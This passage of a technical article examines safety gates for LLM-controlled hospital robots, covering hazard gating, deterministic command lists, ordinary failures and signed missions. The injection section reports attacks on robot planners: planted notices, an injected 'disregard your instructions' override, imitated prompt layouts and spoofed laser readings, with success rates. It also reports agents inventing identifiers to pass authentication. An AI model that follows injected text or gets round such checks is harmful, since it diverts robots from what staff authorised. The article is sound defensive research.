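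For the tea, the LLM might list a burn as a physical hazard and a cup left near the edge of a table as a consequential one. It also has to list missing information, such as whether the patient can hold a cup. It gives each hazard a severity, an estimate of whether the robot can prevent it, and a level of confidence.

The next stage matches these hazards against a library of human-written templates. A template for hot liquids might require a lid and a low speed. The software fills in the actual objects, here the cup and the patient, and marks any hazard that has no template.

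A deterministic gate then applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

| What the earlier stages found | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard that the robot can't prevent | Reject |
| A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Defer and ask the user |
| A hazard with no template | Defer until somebody adds a template |
| Missing information that the LLM marked as critical | Defer and ask the user |
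| A critical hazard that the LLM was unsure about | Defer and ask the user |
| None of these | Authorize |

For the tea, SafeGate would ask whether the patient can hold a cup. After the answer, the LLM repeats its analysis.

If the gate authorizes the order, the software combines the matching templates into a task safety contract. The contract's invariants must always hold (the cup stays upright). Its guards must hold before a particular action (the patient is sitting up before the handover). Its abort conditions stop the robot immediately (somebody steps between the arm and the bed). The planner receives the contract as written constraints. A separate program simulates the plan step by step and checks it against the contract. If the plan still fails the check after repeated repairs, SafeGate rejects the order.

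While the robot works, a monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both before and after. If the monitor detects a violation, the robot halts, and the planner can't override the halt.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages, with GPT-4o as the LLM, on a synthetic benchmark of 230 commands. They compared SafeGate with two LLMs used alone as judges and with two systems based on safety constraints, SELP and RoboGuard. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which fit 229 commands, so one command seems to be missing from the scores.

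| System | Harmless commands accepted, of 83 | Harmful commands accepted, of 100 | Questions asked about ambiguous commands, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | Can't ask |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Can't ask |

SafeGate held up six of the 83 harmless commands, rejecting two and asking an unnecessary question about four. At that rate, a robot given 50 harmless commands a day would hold up three or four. GPT-4o alone held up 40 of the 83, so adding the matrix and rules made the same model far more useful. The comparison is less fair to SELP, which assumes that the original command is safe and checks the plan.

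SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands. In one of Obi and colleagues' examples, someone asks for a bottle from the fridge without saying what the bottle contains. The right response to such commands was a request for more information, which SafeGate gave for only 13 of 46. GPT-4o by itself gave this response to nearly all of them, but also to many harmless commands.

In the simulations, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous household tasks, while RoboGuard authorized 28 of them. SELP authorized all ten tasks with missing information but rejected most of those with dangerous after-effects. Every scenario was hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would also have had a perfect score. Obi and colleagues report that in their robot trials the templates helped to stop unsafe orders and the system asked for new templates when it needed them. They do not report how many trials they ran or how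 many harmless orders the robot refused.

### If the model leaves out a hazard

SafeGate's rules can only act on what the LLM has listed: hazards that match a template, hazards that don't, and missing information. If the LLM overlooks the only hazard in an order and lists nothing else, none of the rules for rejecting or deferring applies, so the gate authorizes the order.

The later stages don't catch the mistake, because the software builds the contract from M. If M is empty, the contract is empty too, so no plan can violate it and the runtime monitor has nothing to check. With a permitted-command list, by contrast, an action that somebody forgot to list can't run.

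The ambiguous commands suggest that this happens in practice. The rules prevent authorization whenever the LLM marks missing information as critical. So for every ambiguous command that SafeGate authorized, the LLM either hadn't listed the missing fact or hadn't marked it as critical.

The benchmark also made hazards easier to find than they would be in a hospital, because each system received a written description of the scene. A real robot has to produce that description from its sensors. Jindal and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy at identifying the type of risk in written scenarios. On video, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude and 40% lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but a builder should measure it with the robot's own camera.

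A simple test would be to delete one hazard at a time from the LLM's report and record whether any other part of the robot stops the action. Where nothing does, the builder can add a contract that sets limits on speed, force and distance from people for every order. The LLM could then add conditions for a particular order, but if it left one out, the basic limits would still apply.

### A deterministic gate alone

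A gate like ROSClaw's decides without a model, so no wording of an order can make it raise a limit. It is also fast. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a delay of milliseconds per rule, compared with seconds for a large model used as a judge.

The gate can check only what its rules and inputs include. If the list permits `carry(object, room)` and has no parameter for temperature, the gate treats hot tea and cold water the same. The builder can add the parameter, but if the LLM supplies its value, the gate depends on the LLM again. The survey describes software agents that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and others that found a different unsafe route after a refusal. Where possible, the gate should take such values from a sensor or a hospital database.

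For the delivery robot, it makes sense to combine the designs. The prompt includes the limits, a model checks for unlisted hazards, and a deterministic gate on the robot makes the final check. A command runs only if the model doesn't refuse it and the gate allows it. If the model misses a hazard, the gate's limits still apply. If the model raises a false alarm, the delivery waits for a person to review it, and that person's approval should not switch off the gate's limits.

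## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

A nurse says "Station 101", the speech recogniser transcribes it as "Station 103", and the robot takes the medicine to the wrong place. The permitted-command list doesn't block the trip if both stations are on it. Ordinary mistakes like this can occur at every stage between the microphone and the motors, and the list catches some of them much better than others.

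| Failure | Example on the delivery robot | Does the list catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard speech | "103" for "101" | Only if the wrong word leads to something unlisted |
| Ambiguous order | "Take this next door" | No, if both rooms are listed |
| Wrong scene description | The caption omits a trolley | No, though a separate laser check may |
| Invented call | `open_window` | Yes |
| Malformed call | A speed of "slow" | Yes |
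| Wrong interface | Publishing to a topic when the job needs an action | Only if the topic is unlisted |
| Repeated refused call | 1.5 metres per second, again and again | Yes, but the robot gets nowhere |

### Mistakes at each stage

*Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023) reports a small test of speech recognition with 16 robot commands. One non-native English speaker said each command ten times. The recogniser got all 160 right in a quiet room and 149 right with background noise like that of a busy restaurant. The 11 errors fell on five commands. "Move up" never failed, but "open tool" and "close tool" each failed three times in ten, so the 93% average overstates how reliably the recogniser handled the gripper commands in noise.

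Speech recognition errors depend on the speaker as well as the room. Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, ran four recognisers on recordings of many kinds of speech. The one with the best average result got 5.9% of words wrong for accented speech, 20.1% for noisy recordings and 86.1% for speakers with speech impairments. The error rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser sometimes adds words that nobody said, especially when the recording contains a single word. Robot orders are often that short. These errors probably matter more for an assistive arm whose user has trouble speaking than for a nurse's delivery order.

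A speech recogniser can also lose words. In the *VoicePilot* (2024) user study of a feeding robot, some participants started speaking before the beep, and the system missed the beginning of the order. If "don't unlock the cabinet" loses its first word, the robot receives a valid order to unlock it.

An LLM can sometimes work around a bad transcript. *Ain't Misbehavin'* (2024) found speech-recognition errors in 95 of 396 turns of conversation with a tabletop robot, but the LLM mostly stayed on topic. Such errors are more serious in a delivery command, where a wrong station number can send the robot to the wrong place.

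When an order is ambiguous, the LLM may choose badly even among permitted commands. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) asked a mobile robot with an arm for any tool they could use to screw with. A screwdriver and a power drill were on the table. The planner, OpenAI's o3, chose the screwdriver because it was lighter, although the prompt described it as harder to grasp. The planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. A list that permits both tools can't prevent this, but a collision check on the planned movement could.

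Planners also make mistakes when the order doesn't match the scene. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models household tasks and written scene descriptions, after removing every object the task needed from the descriptions. The correct output was no plan. In the harder of two simulated environments, GPT-4o wrongly mentioned the missing objects in 61% of checks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 40%. Both models are now old, but this kind of mistake is still worth testing for.

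A gate that checks each object in a plan against the scene description would refuse a plan to use a washing machine that isn't there. But it would allow another plan that Chakraborty and colleagues found, in which a model turned on the shower because there was no washing machine.

The scene description may also be out of date. Lima and colleagues' prompt required the robot to check for free space before putting an object down, but the robot occasionally skipped the check. A builder can instead put this rule in the gate, so that the gate refuses `place` unless the camera has viewed the surface in, say, the last 30 seconds.

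The list is most useful against invented and malformed calls. In 2023, *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* reported LLM-written programs that tried to send a robot to places that didn't exist. A fixed set of station names prevents this. Sometimes the gate receives no call to check. Anthropic warns in its *migration guide* that with thinking (the model's reasoning before its output) switched off, the model can occasionally write a tool call as plain text. Lima and colleagues saw a related failure in which the LLM explained how to do a task but didn't attempt it. They added another LLM that inspects the log and can prompt the planner to continue.

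*ROS-LLM* (2024) describes a robot that sometimes carried out a correct order twice, repeated it without stopping or got the number of steps wrong. Each command may be valid on its own, so the gate that checks commands can catch the repetition only if it records how many times the order allows that command.

### How often ROSClaw finished its tasks

Cardenas and colleagues gave ROSClaw 20 structured tasks at three levels. A direct task was a single command such as "move forward 1 metre". A contextual task needed a sensor reading first, and a multi-step task might be a patrol between three points. These are the completion rates on TurtleBot3:

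| Model | Direct | Contextual | Multi-step | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 84.3% | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83.8% | 62.9% | 46.0% | 66.8% |

Each condition had only ten trials, and the models date from early 2026, so the pattern across levels is more useful than the ranking of the models. GPT-5.2 scored 84.0% in the comparison with ROSA, on what seem to be the same 20 tasks, which suggests that a gap of one or two points means little.

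Cardenas and colleagues counted a direct command as successful if the log showed that the LLM had used the right operation with suitable parameters, such as a velocity within 10% of the target. The 97.5% success rate therefore mostly measures whether the LLM issued the right command. In a multi-step task, the robot had to come within half a metre of every waypoint, and a blocked critical command counted as a failure even if the robot might have recovered.

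Completion fell on more complicated robots:

| Robot | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot3, wheeled (20 tasks) | 86.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| Go2, four-legged (14 tasks) | 83.0% | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.5% |
| G1, humanoid (10 tasks) | 76.5% | 73.0% | 68.0% | 54.0% |

Cardenas and colleagues left out tasks that didn't suit the robot, so the number of tasks shrinks and the rows don't cover the same work. They attribute the fall to the extra interfaces for walking and arm movement. On the humanoid, Llama published to a topic when it should have used an action in 41% of its failed trials, while Claude used the action interface correctly in 94% of the tasks that needed it.

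They found three main types of failure:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Malformed parameters | 38% for Llama, 8% for Claude |
| Wrong type of operation | 26%, mostly on Go2 and G1 |
| Repeating a blocked command unchanged | 19% across models (31% for Llama, 4% for Claude) |

Some of these figures cover one model and others cover several, so they can't be added together. All three types are likely to leave the robot standing still.

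### How small errors add up

A multi-step task is harder partly because every step has to work. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(all succeed) = pⁿ

If each step of a five-step delivery succeeds 95% of the time, the whole delivery succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so nearly one in four fails. With ten steps, only about 60% succeed. To complete 95% of five-step deliveries, the robot would need a success rate of about 99% at each step. *Enhancing the LLM-Based Robot Manipulation Through Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports the same difficulty with a real robot. Every sub-task succeeded more than 80% of the time, but accumulated errors lowered the success rates of long tasks.

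The formula only roughly fits ROSClaw's results. At its direct-command rate, Claude would need about 12 independent steps to fall to 74%, while Llama would need between four and five to fall to 46%. Both models did the same tasks, so the number of steps can't fully explain the results.

Feedback can improve the 77% because it gives the robot a chance to notice a failure and try again. Suppose it detects a failed step with probability d, and a single retry then works with probability r. The chance of getting through the step becomes

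p + (1 − p) × d × r

With p at 95%, some invented values of d and r give these results:

| Situation | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 95% | 77% |
| Robot detects every failure, and 95% of retries work | 99.75% | 99% |
| Robot detects half the failures, and 95% of retries work | 97.4% | 88% |
| Robot detects every failure, but 20% of retries work | 96% | 82% |

The last row describes correlated errors. If the camera can't detect a glass door, a second attempt with the same camera will probably fail too.

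Correlation between the steps can raise overall success. If one cause, such as a dirty lens, makes all five steps fail on the same trips, more trips will be free of errors, and overall success can be as high as 95%. Correlation lowers success when a small error makes the following steps harder. A robot that stops 15 cm short may count the step as a success and then start the next one from the wrong place. If the success rates fell from step to step, at 95, 93, 91, 89 and 87%, only 62% of trips would succeed.

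Feedback also has to be specific. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave three smaller models impossible tasks and general advice about missing objects, the models still mentioned those objects in 55 to 61% of checks. Feedback that named the invented objects reduced this to between 25 and 42%, which is still high.

A robot can also respond too late to new events. Lima and colleagues' planner checked for them only between actions, and did so irregularly even after repeated changes to the prompt. If the battery ran low just after a long drive began, the robot could keep moving away from its charger until the drive ended.

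### When the central model changes

"Shake and bake" is an American expression for hurrying up or getting ready to go. Cardenas and colleagues gave this order to the same TurtleBot3 under four LLMs:

- Claude turned the robot from side to side and then drove it forward at 0.5 metres per second.
- GPT-5.2 moved it back and forth four times at 0.3 metres per second, without turning.
- Gemini drove it in a spiral.
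- Llama drove it forward at 0.5 metres per second for one second.

No single movement is the correct way to carry out the order, and a speed limit of 1.0 metre per second permits all the speeds listed here. On the structured tasks, differences between models accounted for about three times as much variation as differences between runs of one model.

A hospital would notice this when its supplier replaces the central model. If the delivery robot has moved to the wall for months when staff tell it to "wait over there", the new model might send it into the nearest empty room instead. The list and the gate have not changed, and neither reports a problem. In ROSClaw, swapping the LLM takes less than two minutes, far less time than it takes to find out how the new one behaves.

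A newer model can also be worse at a specific task. In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned missing objects in 20% of checks, and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned them in 62%.

A setting may stop working without an error message. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts the temperature setting that Sonnet 4.6 accepted. The service ignores the setting and processes the request anyway, so a builder who relied on it might not notice the change.

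### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Temperature controls how randomly an LLM chooses its next token. The model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and at temperature T the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. At zero, the software picks that token, so the same prompt should always produce the same output.

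On a hosted model, the same command often doesn't produce the same output, because the model's scores can change slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 on an ordinary computer, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the batch size affects how it groups the additions. The nurse's command can therefore produce a different output when the server is busier.

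To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 continued one way and eight another. After the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 outputs were the same. The change increased the time for a speed test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. Customers who rent a model usually can't change these calculations.

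*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none on those near 0 or 1. A clear order for Station 101 should therefore nearly always give the same destination, but if two tools are equally good, the one selected could change between runs. A structured call is also much shorter than 102 tokens, so outputs have less chance to diverge unless the model reasons at length first.

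Some models don't let the builder control temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has no temperature setting. DeepSeek's R1 accepts the setting, but it has no effect. When *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested R1 twice with the same prompt, the answers matched but the reasoning differed.

A builder can make the gate return the same decision every time it gets the same call and robot state. The robot's behavior would still vary, even with a perfectly repeatable model, because its laser readings and camera images are never quite the same twice.

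### Remedies and their costs

Read-back means the robot states what it is about to do, such as "medicine package to Station 101". Ordinary code should produce the sentence from the structured call. If the robot reads back the transcript instead, the nurse can catch a misheard word but not a misinterpretation. At five seconds each, read-backs for 50 deliveries a day would take about four minutes. Hunt and colleagues describe a visual version, in which the system generates a picture of the intended result before the robot starts, giving the user more time to intervene.

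Users can't always tell by watching a robot whether its behaviour has changed. In the *VoicePilot* study, some participants missed changes in the feeding robot's behaviour and others noticed changes that hadn't happened, particularly in speed and scoop size.

With confirmation, the robot also waits for a yes before it moves. A nurse who notices a mistake can then stop the order, but this takes longer, and people who confirm 50 correct orders a day may start saying yes without listening. It makes sense to save confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, such as unlocking the cabinet. A button is probably better than a spoken "yes", because Pekarek Rosin and colleagues found that speech recognisers can output words nobody said when an utterance is very short.

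A retry limit ends the loop of refused calls. After three refusals, for example, the robot could move to a safe place and call for help, though it will sometimes give up on a job that a fourth attempt would have completed. The number of retries should depend on why the command was refused, because a trolley in the way may move within a minute, but a speed above the permitted maximum will always be refused. Before repeating a command that ran but returned no result, the software should check whether the robot has already carried it out.

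Regression tests are fixed tests that the builder repeats after every change to the model, its settings or the prompt. They should cover vague orders, missing objects and refused commands as well as normal deliveries, and should preferably be run in a simulator first. Running 40 tasks ten times each at ROSClaw's speeds would take roughly one to four hours of LLM time. Staff would still have to judge the robot's responses to vague orders.

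Ten trials can easily miss an occasional fault. A model that gets an order wrong 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten. The builder would need 59 correct trials in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. *Validating Formal Specifications* ran GPT-5 three times on 43 software requirements. Overall success stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid results varied between runs for ten of the requirements. The robot's builder should compare the old and new models order by order, and keep the old model available while doing so.

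## How does the gate tell the owner's order from a stranger's?

In the earlier example, a printed notice redirected the delivery robot from Station 101 to Station 103. A plain permitted-command list allows that trip because the route is safe and both stations are listed.

Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. For a plan P, they define it as a product of three terms, each of which is 0 or 1:

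hijack(P) = executable(P) × safe(P) × (1 − authorized(P))

The result is 1 only if the robot can carry out the plan, every step passes the safety check, and at least one step is outside the mission. This kind of attacker has a reason to keep the robot safe, because a plan with a dangerous step would fail the safety check.

### How often planners follow a stranger's text

According to *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), prompt injection works because LLMs can't reliably distinguish data from instructions.

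In the RIPA experiments, published in June 2026, Dorzhiev measured how often injected text could redirect a simulated TurtleBot3 running ROS 2. The robot was supposed to drive to zone A, and an attack counted as successful if it drove towards zone B. Dorzhiev tried three injected texts on five models, with 100 runs for each combination. One text openly told the model to disregard its instructions, and the other two imitated the layout of a prompt.

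| Model | Parameters | Open override | Imitated layout, first text | Imitated layout, second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | About 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The average is 83.5%, and the results show no clear relation to model size. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model failed every time, while two models in between resisted the open override completely. Dorzhiev tested only one model of each size, and the models differ in developer and training, so the results can't isolate the effect of size. They do suggest that a builder shouldn't rely on a larger model as a defence. Four of the five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer planners may do better.

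The 61% figure shows why the number of runs matters, since DeepSeek had seemed to fail every time when there were only five. The figure is also a little low, because the model's server took more than eight seconds to respond in 15 of the 100 runs, and Dorzhiev counted these as failed attacks. The attack succeeded in about 72% of the other 85.

Dorzhiev also tested sound and range data, using only DeepSeek and 30 runs per attack. For sound, a speech recogniser transcribed each synthetic recording once, and the attacks succeeded in 97 to 100% of runs. One transcript had a word error rate of 92%, but the LLM still followed the injected order in 29 of 30 runs, so a bad transcript is not much protection. Because each set of 30 runs reused one transcript, the test provides little evidence of how well a voice would carry across a noisy ward.

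A program sent false laser range readings through ROS 2, and the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended in all 90 runs. Dorzhiev expected this because the system did not check the readings against another sensor. The attack requires access to the robot's internal messages, which would also let the attacker send velocity commands directly.

The simulation was much simpler than a hospital. In the text and sound tests, the robot had only two destinations, so an attack had to change only one choice. The legitimate order and the injected text arrived in one message, with no separate operator's order for comparison. The rates measure how easily these models switch between two options, and a robot on a long errand might be harder to redirect.

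In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) provide some evidence on longer errands. They used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, to control robots in a simulated kitchen. When they added false notices to a robot's observations, it completed on average 63% of an injected goal with two steps, but only 15% of one with four steps. These figures are rough because each condition had only five runs. In 10 of 80 single-robot runs, the robot completed both its real task and the injected goal. A hospital that checked only whether the medicine arrived would miss such an attack.

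Nagaraja and colleagues also tested robots that shared one LLM call. When only the first robot's observations included the notice, the second robot acted on it in all five runs. When only the second robot's observations included it, the first robot never acted on it. They attribute this to the order of the robots in the prompt, but an LLM processes the whole prompt before it outputs any action, so the cause is unclear. In a hospital with a shared central network, a notice can therefore affect a robot that never passed it.

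Published jailbreaks of LLM-controlled robots also have high success rates, according to Huang and colleagues, though they can take many queries and considerable access to the model.

### Why the wording isn't enough

A builder might try to filter out suspicious text before it reaches the LLM. Dorzhiev's filter blocked all the attacks it was written for, but reworded or disguised attacks got through in about 10% of trials. It also blocks any text that names both zones, so it would refuse an ordinary order to carry something from one to the other. The 20 harmless commands used to test it each named only one zone, so they didn't reveal this problem.

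Better filtering would not solve the basic problem, because a nurse may have a good reason to redirect the robot to Station 103 and could use exactly the same words as the notice.

Ignoring all text in the surroundings doesn't work either. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that a "turn right" sign may direct a vehicle around a roadblock or away from its proper route. In one comparison, an agent built on GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, but only 3.7% of the helpful text. When they added one model to extract the text and another to judge whether the agent should follow it, the agent followed 97% of the helpful text and still none of the misleading text.

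This seems useful for warnings that a model can compare with the scene, such as a wet-floor sign. It is less useful for the notice about Station 103. Stations close for many ordinary reasons, so the notice is plausible whether or not it is genuine, and the camera image doesn't show who put it up.

The gate therefore needs provenance, a record of where each piece of input came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a record for tool calls that covers the tool, its arguments, the result and how that result affects later actions. For the delivery robot, the record would show that 101 came from the nurse and 103 from the camera.

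*ToolFence* (2026) describes a design that labels each parameter in a software agent's calls as coming from the user's request, a named tool or the model. But another LLM makes the final decision, so the system has the usual weaknesses of a model used as judge. The "user" label means only that the value appears word for word in the request. If a nurse said "101, not 103", both numbers would get the label.

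A trustworthy source can also supply the wrong value. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that provenance checks on software agents accept values from trusted sources even when the user didn't authorize using them. For example, the hospital's own database might list Station 103 as the destination of another package. To catch this mistake, the gate has to compare the call with what the nurse ordered.

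### A mission the operator signs

Chepuri and Srivastava's AuthGuard-R, published in September 2026, gives the gate a record of the order that the LLM can't change. For the trip to Station 101, the process would be:

1. Software turns the nurse's request into a structured mission. The fields include the robot's identity, the permitted actions, the package, the permitted regions, numerical limits, an expiry time of 14:30 and a nonce, which is a number the system uses only once. An LLM may suggest values, but ordinary code checks them. If the nurse says only "the office", the software has to ask which one.
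2. The nurse reviews and confirms the mission. The screen highlights permissions that affect privacy or safety.
3. The nurse's key signs the mission. Software first computes a hash, a short string that in practice is different for every mission, and then uses the secret key to produce a signature for it. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the secret key signed exactly these fields. If somebody changes 101 to 103, the signature no longer matches.
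4. The LLM proposes an action. Code converts the proposal into a standard form and labels where its values came from.
5. The authorization gate compares the action with the signed mission.
6. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is safe in the robot's current situation.

The provenance rule applies to each field separately, since one prompt can mix an authorized order with text from a wall. For this robot, the rule might look like this:

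| Field | Sources that may set it |
|---|---|
| Destination, package, permission to record | Authenticated operator or supervisor |
| Current position, obstacles, battery level | Trusted sensors |
| Next action to propose | LLM |

The LLM may consider text from the camera, ordinary speech and retrieved documents when it plans, but none of them can set these fields. If the camera shows a real wet-floor sign, for example, the LLM can choose another corridor that the mission permits.

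The gate hardly needs the label to check the destination, because 103 doesn't match the signed value of 101. The label matters more for conditions. For example, if the mission lets the robot return to its charger when the battery is low, the gate can use the label to accept evidence of a low battery from the battery sensor but not from a notice on the wall.

The authorization gate makes its checks in a fixed order and stops when one fails:

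| Check | Example of what it stops |
|---|---|
| Certificate and signature | A mission that a stranger wrote or altered |
| Required fields and expiry time | A delivery after 14:30 |
| Nonce and mission status | Reuse of yesterday's mission |
| Robot identity | Use of this mission by another robot |
| Action, package, region, limits, conditions and provenance | The trip to Station 103 |
| Extra approvals | Entry to a restricted area without a supervisor's signature |

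To detect reuse, the system must keep a record of finished missions. If it restores an old copy of that record after a crash, yesterday's mission could become valid again, so the record needs storage that a restart can't roll back. The gate also logs each decision, and each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it. Someone who edits an old entry would have to change all the later ones to hide the edit, and a separately stored copy of the latest hash would reveal those changes.

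For a state s, action a and time t, the rule for running an action is

run(s, a, t) = G_A(s, a, t) AND G_S(s, a)

where G_A is the authorization gate's decision and G_S is the safety gate's. The trip to 103 passes G_S and fails G_A. A trip to 101 through a corridor blocked by a bed passes G_A and fails G_S. Neither runs.

Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that the LLM planner can't expand its own authority. Suppose an attacker can make the LLM output anything. The authorization gate passes an action only if it belongs to Π_M(s, t), the set of actions that mission M allows in state s at time t. This set doesn't depend on the LLM's explanations, and changing M requires a new signature from an authorized key. Without such a key, the attacker can only choose among actions already in the set.

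The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signature and that the gate's code, clock and information about the robot are correct. It also assumes that every command goes through the gate, so the guarantee no longer applies if the gate's program crashes and the controller starts accepting the LLM's output directly.

Engineers have also used signed task specifications on a physical robot. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robot security, describes programs on the R1 robot that were generated from a signed task specification and aborted forbidden steps in under 4 milliseconds. This suggests that such checks can be fast enough, although that system protected task scripts from tampering and didn't have to check an LLM's changing plans.

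### What the tests covered

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested eleven hand-built unauthorized actions, including a changed destination, a swapped object, a reused mission and a missing approval. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven, and the two gates together rejected them all. Because the actions were chosen to pass the safety gate, the test shows that such actions exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

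The two gates also accepted all seven harmless actions used as controls. Seven is too few to estimate how often false refusals would occur in a hospital. Gates that refused a third of legitimate actions would still have about a 6% chance of accepting seven in a row.

In the next tests, LLMs received a mission together with injected text and proposed an action. Some trials used fixed templates for the injected text, while in others a second copy of the model rewrote it after each response.

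| Planner | Source of the injected text | Trials in which the planner followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed template | 11 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten by a model | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed template | 50 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten by a model | 36 of 60 |

The planners followed an injected change in 109 of 240 trials, and the authorization gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. Claude followed injected changes much less often than Qwen overall, but with the fixed templates it accepted a swapped object in all ten trials. It refused every changed destination, so a hospital that had tested Claude only with those would have missed this weakness.

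The 109 rejections cover only five kinds of change. The trials included six, with ten runs of each kind per row of the table, but neither planner ever followed text meant to activate a forbidden tool, so the gate was never tested on that kind. Once the gate's code rejects Station 103, it will reject the same call every time, so repeating the call doesn't test the gate further. The perfect score is good evidence that the code implements the rule, but it doesn't show how the gate would handle a kind of action that the code misreads.

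An early Claude run revealed a mistake in the rules. The mission was meant to let the robot return to its base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but that condition was missing, so the gate accepted an unwanted return. After the condition was added, the gate rejected the same action.

This work is preliminary, as Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge. They tested the gate only on symbolic actions and have not yet run it in a ROS 2 loop, where the robot moves, its sensor readings change and the LLM plans again. They also did not test long missions or compare the gate directly with established defences.

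### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't mean the order is sensible. A mission that permits any delivery on the first floor until midnight can be validly signed and still give an attacker a lot of freedom. Hospital staff may prefer broad missions because they cause fewer interruptions, so the software should probably limit how broad a mission can be.

The nurse may also confirm an order without reading it. If the station number was misheard, the gate will then approve the wrong trip and refuse the right one. The experiments tested planners and code but did not measure how carefully people read a screen. Ameur and colleagues also leave human confirmation for later study. Having the nurse select the station from a short list might catch more mistakes than a "yes" button, but would add a few seconds to each order.

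The wrong person can also use a valid key. If a nurse walks away from an unlocked workstation, a visitor may be able to sign a mission with her key. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude stolen keys and malicious operators from their proof, so the hospital has to handle these risks separately, for example with short login sessions and a second signature for sensitive deliveries.

The gate also depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. If the robot is at Station 103 but its navigation software reports Station 101, the gate may let it unlock the cabinet at Station 103. The medicine would then be in the wrong place even though the signature is correct. A separate check at the door, such as the receiving nurse's badge, would make this less likely.

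False range readings cause a similar problem. The provenance rule lets trusted sensors update the robot's state, so a false reading on the normal laser topic could receive a trusted label. The signed mission would still keep the destination from changing, but the robot might turn or stop for an obstacle that isn't there. To detect this, the builder needs a second sensor or a way to verify which program sent the reading.

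The code that translates the LLM's output must correctly describe what the robot will do. If it turns both "open the cabinet" and "check the cabinet" into the same standard action, the gate may approve a harmless check while the robot opens the cabinet. Builders can test this without an LLM by running every available tool call through the code and comparing the results with what the robot does.

### Recognising the speaker

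A robot that takes spoken orders could check the speaker's voice instead of requiring a signature. This is convenient for a nurse whose hands are full, but a voice is weaker proof of authority than a signature.

*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) describes the two phases of speaker verification. During enrolment, the system converts a recording of a known person into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that represents the voice. During verification, it does the same with a new recording and compares the two. *CBW* (2025) gives the usual calculation. If f turns a recording into numbers and the nurse provides n recordings x₁ to xₙ, her voiceprint v is the average

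v = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

The system accepts a new recording x if

similarity(f(x), v) > T

The builder chooses the threshold T. A high threshold keeps out more strangers but may also reject the nurse when she has a cold or speaks through a mask. A low threshold has the opposite effect. A digital signature avoids this trade-off because it either matches the mission or doesn't.

The risk of accepting a stranger grows with the number of enrolled staff. As *CBW* explains, a system with several enrolled speakers accepts a recording if it matches any one of them. If a stranger has a probability q of matching one voiceprint, and the matches are independent, the probability of matching at least one of N voiceprints is

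1 − (1 − q)^N

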